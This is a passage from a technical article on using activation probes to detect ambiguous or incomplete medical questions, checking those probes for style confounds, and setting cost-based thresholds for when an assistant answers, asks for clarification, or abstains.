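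The rewriting instructions contain six more example pairs. Four of the six originals contain digits and none of the rewrites do, so the rule "a question without digits is ambiguous" would label 10 of the 12 texts correctly. Length would predict the labels poorly here, because four of the rewrites are longer than their originals. The full dataset may differ, but these examples are a reason to check vocabulary and numbers as well as length.

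The problem is easier to see in a grid of wording against completeness:

| Wording | Every needed fact given | A needed fact missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exam style | CV-MedBench's clear questions | Mostly absent |
| Everyday style | Mostly absent | CV-MedBench's ambiguous questions |

A detector of missing facts and a detector of everyday wording would give the same results on the two kinds of question that make up most of the dataset. Liu and colleagues compared their probe with six other uncertainty methods, but not with a classifier that uses only a question's length or vocabulary, so it is unclear from their results how much of the AUROC comes from style.

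This kind of error has happened before. In *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022) trained probes on the activations of early language models to separate 461 ambiguous image captions from 461 clear ones. The probes did better than guessing, but a classifier that used only word frequencies did about as well, partly because words such as "man" and "woman" were more typical of the clear captions. At one layer, the probe was 58% accurate and the word-frequency classifier was 66% accurate.

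They also warn against reading too much into cluster plots. Liu and colleagues' plots, made with a different method, show that clear and ambiguous questions produce different activations, but a difference in the questions' style could produce the same clusters.

The missing check is easy to run. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) includes it for probes that detect how demanding a question is. The paper reports that length was about equal across the categories and that simple text classifiers fell well short of the probes' 90% accuracy.

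### Questions that nobody rewrote

One way around the problem is to use questions that were already ambiguous or clear when people wrote them, as Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) did in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. They criticized Zhang and colleagues' design, which compared ambiguous questions with versions that had the missing detail added, because adding detail systematically changes the wording. Zhang and colleagues' probes were also most accurate in early layers, which deal more with words than with meaning, so the probes may have detected the added text rather than the ambiguity.

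The first half of this criticism applies equally to CV-MedBench, but the second half applies less well because Liu and colleagues' best layers ranged from 9 to 32.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained simple classifiers on activations from five models and compared them with six scores based on the models' answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Final-layer activations | Middle-layer activations | Six output scores |
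| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AmbigQA | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| NCQA | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.57 |
| TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 to 0.57 |

On AmbigQA, the final-layer activations of the other four models also scored between 0.71 and 0.73. So the activations contain some information about ambiguity that the answers mostly don't, even when the questions haven't been rewritten.

However, the signal is much weaker than the earlier results suggested. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.73 corresponds to about 67% accuracy on a balanced set. Zhang and colleagues reported 90.7% accuracy for the same model on AmbigQA questions paired with rewrites.

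Style can't explain that whole difference. Staliūnaitė and colleagues took activations from the last token of the model's answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues averaged them over the question. Natural questions are also harder to sort, since a clear one may be only slightly clearer than an ambiguous one. For example, a separate classifier that Staliūnaitė and colleagues built from output scores gave "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" a 0.53 chance of being ambiguous (the answer could be 256 in total or 21 before the difficulty levels off) and "How many lines are there in a sonnet?" a 0.44 chance.

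The weak results on the other two datasets are hard to interpret. A language model wrote the ambiguity labels for TriviaQA, and they may contain many errors. NCQA has only 100 validation questions, and its uncertainty comes from conflicting evidence rather than missing details. The probe scored 0.31 on NCQA with one model's final-layer activations, far below chance, which suggests the figures for that dataset are mostly noise.

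Even the AmbigQA result needs a further check. Ambiguous and unambiguous natural questions can also differ in topic or length, and Staliūnaitė and colleagues did not compare the activation probe with a text-only classifier.

### How much transfer and steering prove

The probes work on datasets they weren't trained on, which is the best reply to the style objection. Zhang and colleagues' probes, which use only one to three neurons, transferred between AmbigQA and SituatedQA in both directions. Liu and colleagues' probes transferred between medical exams. A probe that had only learned which topics were common in one dataset would have failed on another.

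However, the same stylistic difference runs through all the datasets within each study, so a probe that relied on style would transfer too.

A model can learn the procedure behind a test and carry that skill to new examples made the same way, which can make its score misleading. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a task very different from detecting ambiguity, where a model had to search for a reworded copy of a maths problem. The researchers trained one model on pairs that a different company's language model had written with the test's own prompt, and another on pairs that algebra software had verified. On the easiest level, the first model ranked the right document top 62% of the time, compared with 17% for the second. On real duplicates, which human authors had printed in two languages, the first model's lead shrank from 45 percentage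 points to about 10, and both models did worse than one without either kind of training.

The medical transfer results are weak evidence that the MedQA probes relied partly on long descriptions and measurements. Most MedQA questions are case descriptions, unlike most MedMCQA questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on MedQA scored 0.894 on MedMCQA, while one trained on MedMCQA scored 0.979 on MedQA. The figures for Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B were 0.874 and 0.986. Other differences between the exams could also explain this gap. Length is unlikely to fully explain the probes' performance, since the MedQA probes still scored far above chance on MedMCQA questions, which have much less text to cut.

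Zhang and colleagues' low false-alarm rate on TriviaQA is also less reassuring than it looks. Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous. If that holds for the 1,000 questions in the test, about 160 were ambiguous. The most cautious probe flagged only 15 questions in total, so it would have missed at least nine in ten of the ambiguous ones.

Steering addresses a separate question, whether the model uses the information the probe finds. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes probe accuracy as only correlational because the model may not use that information. However, changing the one to three neurons that Zhang and colleagues identified did make models abstain more often.

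But those neurons may just encode a general tendency to decline to answer. The researchers also added a suffix to each question to reinforce the style of response they wanted, so the direction may partly reflect the suffix. Every group of neurons they steered included the chosen ones. Steering an equal number of random neurons would have shown whether the effect depended on the chosen ones.

A medical probe can still work when the style of the text changes if its training data don't link style to the label. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to detect whether a medical answer was correct. Each fact had a right and a wrong answer in the same style, so style didn't predict the label. When the wording changed from textbook language to patient language, clinical shorthand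 and slang, the average AUROC fell by about 0.10, from 0.78. These probes detected correctness, but the same design would work for ambiguity.

Activations probably carry some information about missing facts. The best evidence is the AmbigQA result without rewrites and the transfer that Kamiński and colleagues found between sets of incomplete maths problems made by different groups. Neither result justifies expecting an AUROC of 0.99 on patients' questions.

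### A class label is not an amount of uncertainty

Even a probe that ignores style doesn't measure entropy. If a share q of the training questions with a certain pattern of activations are ambiguous, the probe minimizes its average loss on them by giving each one a score of q. The number of possible answers and how many people each one suits don't affect that score.

If "yes" is the right answer to a question for 99 people in 100, that question has far less entropy than one with four equally common answers. But if both are labelled "ambiguous", a probe that predicts the labels perfectly scores both at 1. A question rewritten to leave out details may even have no entropy. For example, removing a man's age and medical history from a description of crushing chest pain makes it vaguer, but the advice is still to call an ambulance.

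*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that detecting ambiguity in a question differs in practice from estimating confidence in a model's answer. Probes trained on ambiguity labels from 1,000 AmbigQA questions were unreliable for estimating confidence. They improved on an ordinary probe in 8 of 12 settings, and their failures were often severe. Probes trained on artificially created gaps in knowledge improved on the ordinary probe in 11 of 12 settings.

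An assistant needs to know how much the user's answer to a clarifying question would help. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) defines *specification uncertainty* as the expected reduction in risk from clarification. Input clarification ensembling estimates this quantity in bits. In tests with text, images and audio, specification uncertainty was the most informative score for detecting incomplete inputs.

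This measure takes more compute than a probe, but a builder could calculate it for a few hundred questions and check whether the probe ranks them in a similar order. If it doesn't, the probe may still be useful for sorting questions into two groups, but the builder shouldn't use its scores to decide which question is more urgent to clarify.

### The rash that became clear too soon

Liu and colleagues' example of the itchy rash shows the risk of treating a class score as a measure of completeness. After the user supplied three of the six kinds of information requested, including that they had used a new scented lotion, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.39, below the cut-off of 0.5. The model then recommended hydrocortisone and, for severe itching, diphenhydramine, without knowing the user's age, medical history or current medicines.

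The medicines a person already takes matter because diphenhydramine adds to the drowsiness that sleeping pills and opioid painkillers cause, and some cold and sleep remedies contain it. Even if we read the score as a probability, 0.39 means there is about a two in five chance that the question is ambiguous.

The new facts may have lowered the score, as they should. But the second message was also longer, at 33 words instead of 16, and "No swelling or fever" sounds like a line from an exam question. A single example can't separate these explanations. To test them, a builder could write another 33-word reply about where the user bought the lotion and its price, with nothing about the rash. If the score fell just as far, the length or style of the reply would be the more likely cause.

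The second message doesn't mention the arm, which is a useful fact because people generally shouldn't put hydrocortisone on their face without medical advice. If the system scored that message alone, the question's score improved even though it had lost this fact.

### Six tests for a probe

| Test | Result in the probe's favour | Result against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train a classifier on length alone, then on words and digits | Its AUROC is far below the probe's | Its AUROC is close to the probe's |
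| Put clear questions into lay wording and keep every fact | Scores stay low | Scores rise towards those of ambiguous questions |
| Remove one decisive fact | The score rises | The score hardly changes |
| Remove one irrelevant fact | The score hardly changes | The score rises as much as for a decisive fact |
| Shuffle the training labels | AUROC on new questions falls to about 0.5 | AUROC stays clearly above 0.5 |
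| Use real patient questions with clinicians' labels | The probe clearly beats the text classifier | The probe does no better than the text classifier |

**Length and vocabulary.** This test should come first because it takes minutes and doesn't need the language model. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a version that counts short sequences of characters, which captures vocabulary, digits and punctuation. If the test scores close to the probe, the probe may rely on style, and the dataset can't rule this out.

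*Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that pass a harder version of this test. They predicted which capabilities a request called for, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got every label right for 60% of the requests, compared with 36% to 39% for three text-only classifiers.

A builder can also control for question length. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a step's position in a chain of reasoning by shuffling labels only among steps at the same position. Similarly, a builder can sort the questions into bands of similar length and shuffle the labels within each band. A second probe trained on these labels can still learn that short questions are more often ambiguous, but little else. The real probe's AUROC minus the second probe's shows how much the real probe has learned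 beyond length. If the real probe scores 0.99 and the second scores 0.95, most of the real probe's performance comes from length.

The vignette about burning on urination could be rewritten in lay wording as "I'm 23 and 22 weeks pregnant, and since yesterday it has burned when I pee", followed by her temperature and every other finding in plain words. A clinician should confirm that the rewrite leaves nothing out. Incomplete questions in clinical wording are just as useful. For example, "23F, dysuria. Best treatment?" omits the pregnancy, so it should score high. These two sets fill the empty cells of the grid. Using more than one writer or language model, as Mishra and colleagues did, would keep the test from depending on one writer's habits.

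A pair of tests checks whether the probe's score rises when a question loses a decisive fact but not when it loses an irrelevant one. For example, someone might ask, "I'm 34 and 31 weeks pregnant. I have no other conditions and take no medicines. I bought ibuprofen at the station. Can I take it for a sore knee?" Removing "and 31 weeks pregnant" should raise the score, while removing "at the station" should not. The two cuts are almost the same length, so a probe that measures length would react to both about equally.

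It is better to compare changes in z, the number the probe converts into a score between 0 and 1, than changes in the score. A rise of 2 in z moves the score from 0.02 to 0.12 if z starts at −4, but from 0.27 to 0.73 if z starts at −1.

The decisive-fact test is probably the hardest of the six, because nothing in a question's wording shows that a fact is missing. A builder should first check that the model's answer changes when the question includes the fact. If the answer doesn't change, a flat score may be due to gaps in the model's medical training instead of a fault in the probe.

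*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) argues that uncertainty should grow as more information is missing. The average score should therefore rise again when a second decisive fact is missing, and again with a third, though it needn't rise for every question.

**Shuffled labels.** The builder randomly reassigns the training labels, retrains the probe and tests it against the correct labels. Mishra and colleagues' probes scored 0.488 on this test, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. A score well above 0.5 points to a mistake in the procedure, such as using the test questions to choose the best of 32 layers. A probe that relies on style can still pass. Shuffling breaks the link between style and label along with every other link, so this test can't replace the text classifier.

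The most important test uses real patient questions, because the other five use edited text or questions from an existing dataset. Two clinicians should read each question separately and say whether any missing fact would change their advice, and if so, which one. Their rate of agreement shows how accurate a probe can be expected to be. The probe should also identify incomplete questions more accurately than the model does when asked directly.

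Mishra and colleagues tested their correctness probes on 84 unedited questions that members of the public had posted online. The AUROC was 0.70 and 0.68 for the two larger models, but only 0.61 and 0.54 for the two smaller ones, so a probe that works on exam questions may not work well on questions from the public. The test set is also small. If half of the 84 questions are ambiguous, a measured AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.10. Using 100 ambiguous and 100 unambiguous questions would reduce it to about 0.07.

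## Deciding whether to answer, ask or abstain

Suppose a probe passes all six tests and gives a user's question a score of 0.4. The assistant still has to decide whether to answer or ask for more detail. Answering may harm the user, and asking may waste their time. The better choice depends on how bad each mistake would be and how often users leave out important facts. It also depends on whether the model would know the right answer if it had those facts.

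### Five possible actions

| Action | When it fits | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | The model knows the answer, and no missing fact would change it | A healthy 30-year-old on no medicines asks about ibuprofen for a sprained ankle |
| Answer separately for each case | A few cases cover almost everyone, and users can tell which one applies to them | "Yes for most healthy adults, but not in late pregnancy, with kidney disease or with a blood thinner" |
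| Ask | The answer depends on facts the user can supply, and there are too many cases to list | A user with "a few health problems" asks which painkiller is best |
| Abstain and refer | The model lacks the knowledge, or the missing fact requires an examination or a test | A user asks about a drug released after the model's training data ended |
| Give urgent advice first | One of the plausible cases is an emergency | A user who has taken ibuprofen for weeks has black stools, which can mean bleeding in the stomach |

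When the uncertainty is aleatoric, the assistant should usually ask a question or give a separate answer for each case, because the user has the missing fact. When it is epistemic, the assistant should refer the user or search a reliable source, because the user can't supply medical knowledge that the model lacks. The patient with chest pain and no angiography result is an exception. The uncertainty is aleatoric, but the patient can't resolve it by replying, so the assistant should refer them.

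Answering separately for each case saves a turn and still helps a user who never replies. But it works only if the user reads to the end and knows which case applies.

Advice about a possible emergency should come before any decision based on an uncertainty score. The assistant should tell the user with black stools to get medical help straight away, because that next step is clear even if the cause of the symptom is very uncertain. It can ask about age and other medicines afterwards.

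### A threshold based on costs

Consider only the choice between answering and asking. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general rule, which is to estimate the probability of each possibility and take the action with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that the question is incomplete. Suppose a needless question costs 1, answering an incomplete question costs 20, and the right choice costs nothing. Asking then costs (1 − p) × 1 on average, and answering costs p × 20. Asking is cheaper when

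1 − p < 20p, or p > 1/21, which is about 4.8%.

Suppose an assistant receives a penalty of 1 for asking for clarification needlessly and 20 for answering an incomplete question. If a question has a 10% chance of being incomplete, the average penalty is 0.9 for asking and 2 for answering, so the assistant should ask even though the question is probably complete. In general, it should ask when the probability that the question is incomplete is greater than the penalty for asking needlessly divided by the sum of the two penalties.

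| Cost of answering an incomplete question (a needless question costs 1) | Ask when the probability exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

Doctors use the same rule to decide on tests. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A builder can set the threshold for asking in a similar way, by asking clinicians how many needless questions they would accept to prevent one answer to an incomplete question. If they say 20, the model should ask when the probability that the question is incomplete is at least 1/21.

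The cost of 20 must be an average over everyone who asks an incomplete question, because most of them would come to no harm. "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" is incomplete, but a yes is dangerous only for users with a contraindication. If a yes would harm 1% of the people who ask, and the harm is 2,000 times as bad as a needless question, the average cost is 20. The cost therefore varies by topic. For a question about dry skin it might be only 2, and the threshold would then be one in three. Elkan makes a similar point about credit cards, where the cost of approving a fraudulent payment depends on the size of the payment.

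This calculation includes no burden for a clarifying question that turns out to be necessary, although answering it takes the user just as much time as answering an unnecessary one. *CATWAY* (2026), which concerns robots that receive unclear instructions, derives a condition that includes the burden of every question. The robot should ask only if the expected benefit of the reply is greater than the burden of the question. With the same numbers, the threshold becomes 1/20, or 5%. If the replies prevent harm in only half of the incomplete questions, the expected benefit halves and the threshold doubles to 10%. The benefit also depends on which question the assistant asks. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes a similar account of when speakers ask for clarification, based on how much they stand to lose by acting without it.

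Liu and colleagues instead tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and picked 0.5 because the probe sorted clear and ambiguous questions most accurately there. Accuracy gives a needless question and an unsafe answer equal weight, as in the first row of the table. They note that a builder can lower the threshold to catch more ambiguous questions, but even the lowest threshold they tried is about twice 1/21. The choice matters little when almost every score is close to 0 or 1, but patients' own questions will probably produce more scores in between.

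Ordinary code should make this comparison, not the language model. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that models failed at simple choices between two options, where one mistake was worse than the other, until they had extra training.

### Correcting for how often questions are incomplete

The threshold of 1/21 applies to a probability, and a probe's score may not be the correct probability for a particular service. Liu and colleagues trained their probe on equal numbers of clear and ambiguous questions. If only one in ten user questions is incomplete, the same score means a much lower probability that a question is incomplete.

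Elkan proves a formula for this correction. If b is the share of incomplete questions in the training data, b′ is the share among users and p is the score, the corrected probability is

p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′).

With balanced training data, b is 0.5 and the formula is easier to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

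p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × b′/(1 − b′).

When one question in ten is incomplete, the last factor is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, so the corrected odds are 1/9 and the probability that the question is incomplete is 10%. A score of 0.9 gives a probability of 50%.

The user's question, which scored 0.4, has a corrected probability of about 7%. That is above the threshold of 1/21 (about 4.8%), so the assistant should ask. It would answer if it used Liu and colleagues' threshold.

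The next table shows the cut-off to apply to the raw score when the probability threshold is 1/21. The last column is for a detector that flags 95% of incomplete questions (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of complete ones (its specificity).

| Users' questions that are incomplete | Ask when the raw score exceeds | Alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.05 | 90% |
| 30% | 0.10 | 80% |
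| 10% | 0.31 | 51% |
| 5% | 0.49 | 33% |
| 1% | 0.83 | 9% |

Liu and colleagues' cut-off of 0.5 would therefore be about right, by coincidence, for a service where 5% of questions are incomplete, but much too high for one where 30% are.

A detector can be useful even if only about half of its alarms are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are incomplete, and the detector flags 95 of them along with 90 of the 900 complete ones. If each needless clarifying question counts as a loss of 1 and each missed case as a loss of 20, the total loss is 190, compared with 900 for asking everyone and 2,000 for answering everyone.

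Even when only 1% of questions are incomplete, the detector leads to a smaller loss than either alternative. At that rate, though, users face about ten needless questions for every useful one. If that makes them give up or reply carelessly, each needless question is a greater loss than the builder assumed.

Elkan's correction works only if the original score is a good probability and only the share of incomplete questions has changed. Neither is safe to assume here. Liu and colleagues' scores were off by about 18 to 25 percentage points on the unfamiliar specialties, and patients leave out facts differently from a language model following instructions. For classifiers that rank cases well but give poor probabilities, Elkan recommends the simpler approach of finding the cut-off by experiment. A builder could have clinicians label a random sample of real questions, add up the errors at each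 possible cut-off, weighted by how serious they are, and choose the cut-off with the lowest total.

### When the model may not know the answer

When referral is a third option, the source of the uncertainty matters. The penalties below are invented. A referral has a penalty of 5 because it delays help. Asking has a penalty of 1, but if the model doesn't know the answer, it then gives a wrong one, which has a penalty of 20.

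| Action | Complete question, model knows the answer | A fact is missing | Complete question, model doesn't know the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Refer | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose a question has a 60% chance of being in the first column, 35% in the second and 5% in the third. The expected loss is 8 for answering, 5 for referring and 2 for asking, so the assistant should ask. If the 35% and 5% are swapped, the expected loss for asking rises to 8 and the other two stay the same, so the assistant should refer. A direct answer has a 40% chance of being unsafe in both cases. A total uncertainty score could be the same for both questions, even though they need different actions.

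Language models have trouble making this distinction. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 1,832 trivia questions from AmbigQA. By default, the models asked for clarification or abstained on only 3% of them. The researchers then gave each model ten of its own sampled answers and told it to choose whether to answer, ask for clarification or abstain. The instructions were to ask for clarification when the answers reflected different readings of the question, and to abstain when they contradicted each other about the facts.

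Accuracy rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points with a second round of this process after any clarification and the best prompt for each model. That figure excludes questions on which the models abstained, so part of the gain comes from skipping hard questions.

The models were better at detecting possible errors than at identifying their causes. Of the questions for which Gemini 2.5 Flash requested clarification, 64% were ambiguous, compared with 54% of those it answered directly. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, the figures were 55% and 53%. Sometimes a model attributed its own errors to an ambiguity that didn't exist. For example, if its sampled answers named different actors for the same role, its clarifying question might refer to film adaptations that were never made.

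A medical model could make the same mistake. If it was uncertain about a dose, it might ask whether the user had tablets or capsules even though the difference didn't matter. The user's answer would make the model's guess look better informed without making it more accurate.

Clarification also helps only if the model can use the reply. When Baan and colleagues replaced the ambiguous questions with clarified versions, Gemini's accuracy rose by 9.6 points, but an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's rose by only 0.6.

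### Ambiguity that the model can recognise

Tang and colleagues build this dependence on the model's knowledge into their definition of ambiguity. A question's *world ambiguity* is the number of right answers it has, and its *model ambiguity* is the number of those answers that a particular model has learned. Their question about the snake in *The Jungle Book* has a world ambiguity of 2, but its model ambiguity is 1 for a model that has learned about only one of the films.

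Tang and colleagues estimate model ambiguity with a method called CircleClar, which goes from an answer to a clarified question and back again.

1. The model lists all the plausible answers to the question. It does this six times, and the system merges answers with the same meaning.
2. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question to which that answer would be the only right one.
3. The model answers the clarified question ten times. The system keeps the original answer if it is the most common reply and appears at least six times.
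4. The system counts the answers it has kept. It abstains if there are none, answers if there is one and asks if there are two or more.

For the ibuprofen question, the first step might produce "yes" and "no". To match "no", the model might write "Can I take ibuprofen for pain at 34 weeks of pregnancy?" If nine of its ten replies to that question are "no", then "no" stays on the list. Two answers remain, so the assistant asks a clarifying question.

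The method shows that the assistant should ask a question, but it doesn't show everything the assistant should ask about. Tang and colleagues treat clarifications as equivalent if they lead to the same answer. For example, pregnancy and kidney disease both lead to "no", so a single "no" on the list can stand for many different contraindications.

The researchers tested CircleClar with two Qwen3 models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 on trivia questions and requests for database searches. It recovered the set of known answers best in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, but its advantage was smaller for the strongest model. On 100 carefully checked trivia questions, GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 68.9 with CircleClar and 68.5 when it listed the answers once. Input clarification ensembling did better, at 77.9, although the researchers had tuned its cut-off for each model and dataset. A builder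 with a strong model may therefore get most of the benefit by asking it once to list the answers.

CircleClar was also the best method overall for choosing whether to answer, ask or abstain. Models did worse when told to apply the same rule without building a list of answers. In most tests, Baan and colleagues' method scored close to what a model would get by always taking the same action. The comparison may favour CircleClar somewhat, because the researchers used a stricter version of its own test to decide which answers each model knew.

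The trivia questions all had more than one right answer, and a model received credit for answering outright whenever it had learned only one of them. Tang and colleagues argue that such a model has no other answer to act on. That is reasonable for trivia but could be dangerous in medicine. For example, a model that hasn't learned that ibuprofen can interact with lithium would answer yes when someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen, without asking about their other medicines.

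CircleClar also drops any case that the model can identify but can't answer. For example, a model might identify that kidney disease affects the dose of a drug but be unable to give the right dose. The assistant should then ask whether the person has kidney disease and, if they do, refer them to a clinician.

A drug's official label is therefore a safer source of cases than the model. Model ambiguity can help with the narrower decision of whether the model is reliable enough to answer after the user replies.

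### Withholding the least certain answers

An older approach to abstention, called *selective prediction*, ranks answers by confidence and withholds the least certain ones. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, tried it with Flan-PaLM, which Google adapted into the medical model Med-PaLM. They had Flan-PaLM answer each MedQA exam question 41 times and used the number of matching answers as the measure of confidence. Its accuracy was 67.6% on the full set, and 82.5% on the questions that remained after it deferred on the least consistent 45%.

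These figures imply that, out of 100 questions, it answered 55 and got about 45 right. It avoided about 23 wrong answers but withheld about 22 right ones. The exam questions were complete, so the experiment tested only whether consistency helps find gaps in a model's knowledge.

*Conformal prediction* lets a builder choose an error rate in advance. The system gives a set of answers instead of a single one, and the set should contain the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. The simplest version has three steps.

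1. The builder takes a set of calibration questions with known answers and records the probability that the model gave to each right answer.
2. The builder finds the level that 90% of those probabilities reach. Suppose it is 0.12.
3. For a new question, the system keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.12.

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 to four options, the set contains the first two. A set with one answer suggests the model is confident, and a larger set is a reason to ask or abstain. The method doesn't need well-calibrated probabilities, because a poor model produces larger sets.

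The 90% is an average over questions like the ones used for calibration. If one question in ten is incomplete, the sets could still meet the target while containing the right answer for 95% of complete questions but only 50% of incomplete ones. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.97 for the ibuprofen question would produce a set containing only "yes". Conformal prediction therefore can't reveal that a fact is missing if the model's probabilities don't reflect it.

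### How often medical models abstain

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal prediction to 1,007 MedQA questions and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. The researchers used four versions of each question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one from which GPT-4.1-mini had removed the most important fact, and one with both changes. They calibrated on 30% of the questions and aimed for 90% coverage.

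The researchers conclude that offering an abstention option increases uncertainty far more than removing a fact does. But an extra option can enlarge the sets of possible answers even if the model's uncertainty doesn't change. When GPT-4.1-nano was prompted to reason step by step on AMBOSS, adding the abstention option increased its average set size from 5.71 options to 6.71. The increase of exactly one suggests that the sets contained every available option both times.

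GPT-4.1, the strongest model in the study, doesn't fit the general pattern either. Without step-by-step prompts or worked examples, its sets on AMBOSS averaged 2.41 options. The average rose to 2.72 with the abstention option and to 3.28 with a fact removed, so the model's probabilities did change when information was missing.

GPT-4.1 never chose to abstain on AMBOSS, even when removing a fact had cut its accuracy from 76% to 60%. The prompt probably contributed, because it stated that only one option was correct and instructed the model to make its "best effort" to select it. Still, the result supports using code to decide whether to abstain based on a score, instead of relying on the model to choose the abstention option.

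Human annotators checked Qwen models' answers to 49 of the questions with a fact removed. They judged that a clinician would abstain or seek more information on 38 of them. The models abstained on seven, and the annotators agreed with five of those choices. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was 71%. Recall, the share of those 38 questions on which the models abstained, was 13%.

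Abstention was appropriate for 78% of the questions, so abstaining on seven chosen at random would have given about the same precision. The precision is therefore weak support for Machcha and colleagues' interpretation that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily. With such a small sample, the results show only that the models abstained far too rarely.

The wording of the abstention option also affects how often models choose it. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on medical questions after replacing the right answer with an option to abstain. On difficult real cases from the medical journal JAMA, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. These questions lacked a right option rather than a fact about the patient, so the rates may differ for incomplete questions. Even so, abstention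 is a weak basis for a safety rule if changing a few words can halve how often it happens.

Giving a model more information about the patient can also make it less likely to abstain when the answer is missing. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) includes 1,500 questions about facts that the patient's records don't state. Four models correctly abstained on 88% to 99% of these questions when given only the most recent visit, but on 70% to 91% when given the full history. An assistant with access to someone's medical records may therefore need a separate check that the records contain the fact it is using.

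### The harm of abstaining too often

A model that abstains more isn't necessarily safer. In Machcha and colleagues' tests with step-by-step prompts, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 56% of complete AMBOSS questions when given the option, and its accuracy fell from 46% to 25%. Removing an important fact raised its abstention rate only to 66%, so most of its abstentions weren't due to the missing fact. Adding four worked examples to the prompt reduced abstention to 17% on complete questions, but also to 30% on incomplete ones.

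Someone who gets no useful advice may put off treatment or turn to a worse source. "See a doctor" is little help to a parent trying to decide at night whether a child's fever can wait until morning. A useful referral includes how soon and where to go, and what to do in the meantime. The builder also has to assign a realistic penalty to referral when comparing policies. If the penalty is zero, the policy with the lowest total penalty is to refer everyone.

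Models sometimes refuse a question because it contains alarming words, rather than because of real uncertainty. *CLINIC* (2025) tests models with safe medical questions that contain phrases such as "kill cancer cells". Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek-R1 refused most often, while GPT-4o-mini was among those that refused least. A system that counts such refusals as signs of ambiguity would ask users for details that don't affect the answer.

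An abstention is more useful if it names the missing fact. In a medical example from *Abstain-R1*, the trained model did this, while ordinary models assumed unstated details and chose a diagnosis.

Outright refusals of medical questions are now rare. *HealMed* (2026) measured refusals for four commercial models in nine languages, with 400 replies per language. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash never did. These figures count only replies with no substantive information, so they leave out vague answers that mostly send the user to a doctor. Refusal rates can also differ between languages. GPT-4o refused none of the questions in English, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, so a builder should measure abstention separately for each language the assistant supports.

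## Choosing what to ask and when to stop

A probe gives "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" a single number. That number can correctly prompt the assistant to ask a question, but it doesn't indicate whether to ask about pregnancy, kidney disease, other medicines or the pain itself. In Liu and colleagues' rash example, the system requested six kinds of information at once. To choose a question, a system has to link the uncertainty to something the user can clarify, such as a phrase in the message or a particular fact.

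### Tracing the uncertainty to a phrase

Lee and colleagues designed their method, ShaQ, to find the phrases that make a text ambiguous. It extends input clarification ensembling, which gives one score to a whole text, such as the question "Can I take a painkiller with my tablets?"

1. A language model picks out the phrases that could have more than one meaning, here "a painkiller" and "my tablets".
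2. A model writes several readings of each phrase. The painkiller might be ibuprofen or paracetamol, and the tablets might be warfarin or an antihistamine.
3. A model answers the question several times for every combination of readings, and another model groups the answers by meaning.
4. The system calculates how far the entropy falls as it settles each phrase, and divides the total among the phrases.

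The last step is complicated because the phrases interact. Suppose the four combinations of painkiller and tablets are equally likely and the answer is "no" only for ibuprofen with warfarin. A quarter of the answers are then "no", so the uncertainty is 0.81 bits. If the system settles the painkiller first, half the time it is paracetamol and no uncertainty remains, and half the time it is ibuprofen and 1 bit remains. The average is 0.5 bits, so settling the painkiller removes 0.31 bits. If the system settles the tablets first, settling the painkiller afterwards removes the remaining 0.5 bits.

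ShaQ averages over the possible orders, so the painkiller gets (0.31 + 0.5)/2, or 0.41 bits. The tablets get the same, and the two shares add up to the original 0.81. This is a *Shapley value*, named after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. For phrase k out of n phrases, it is

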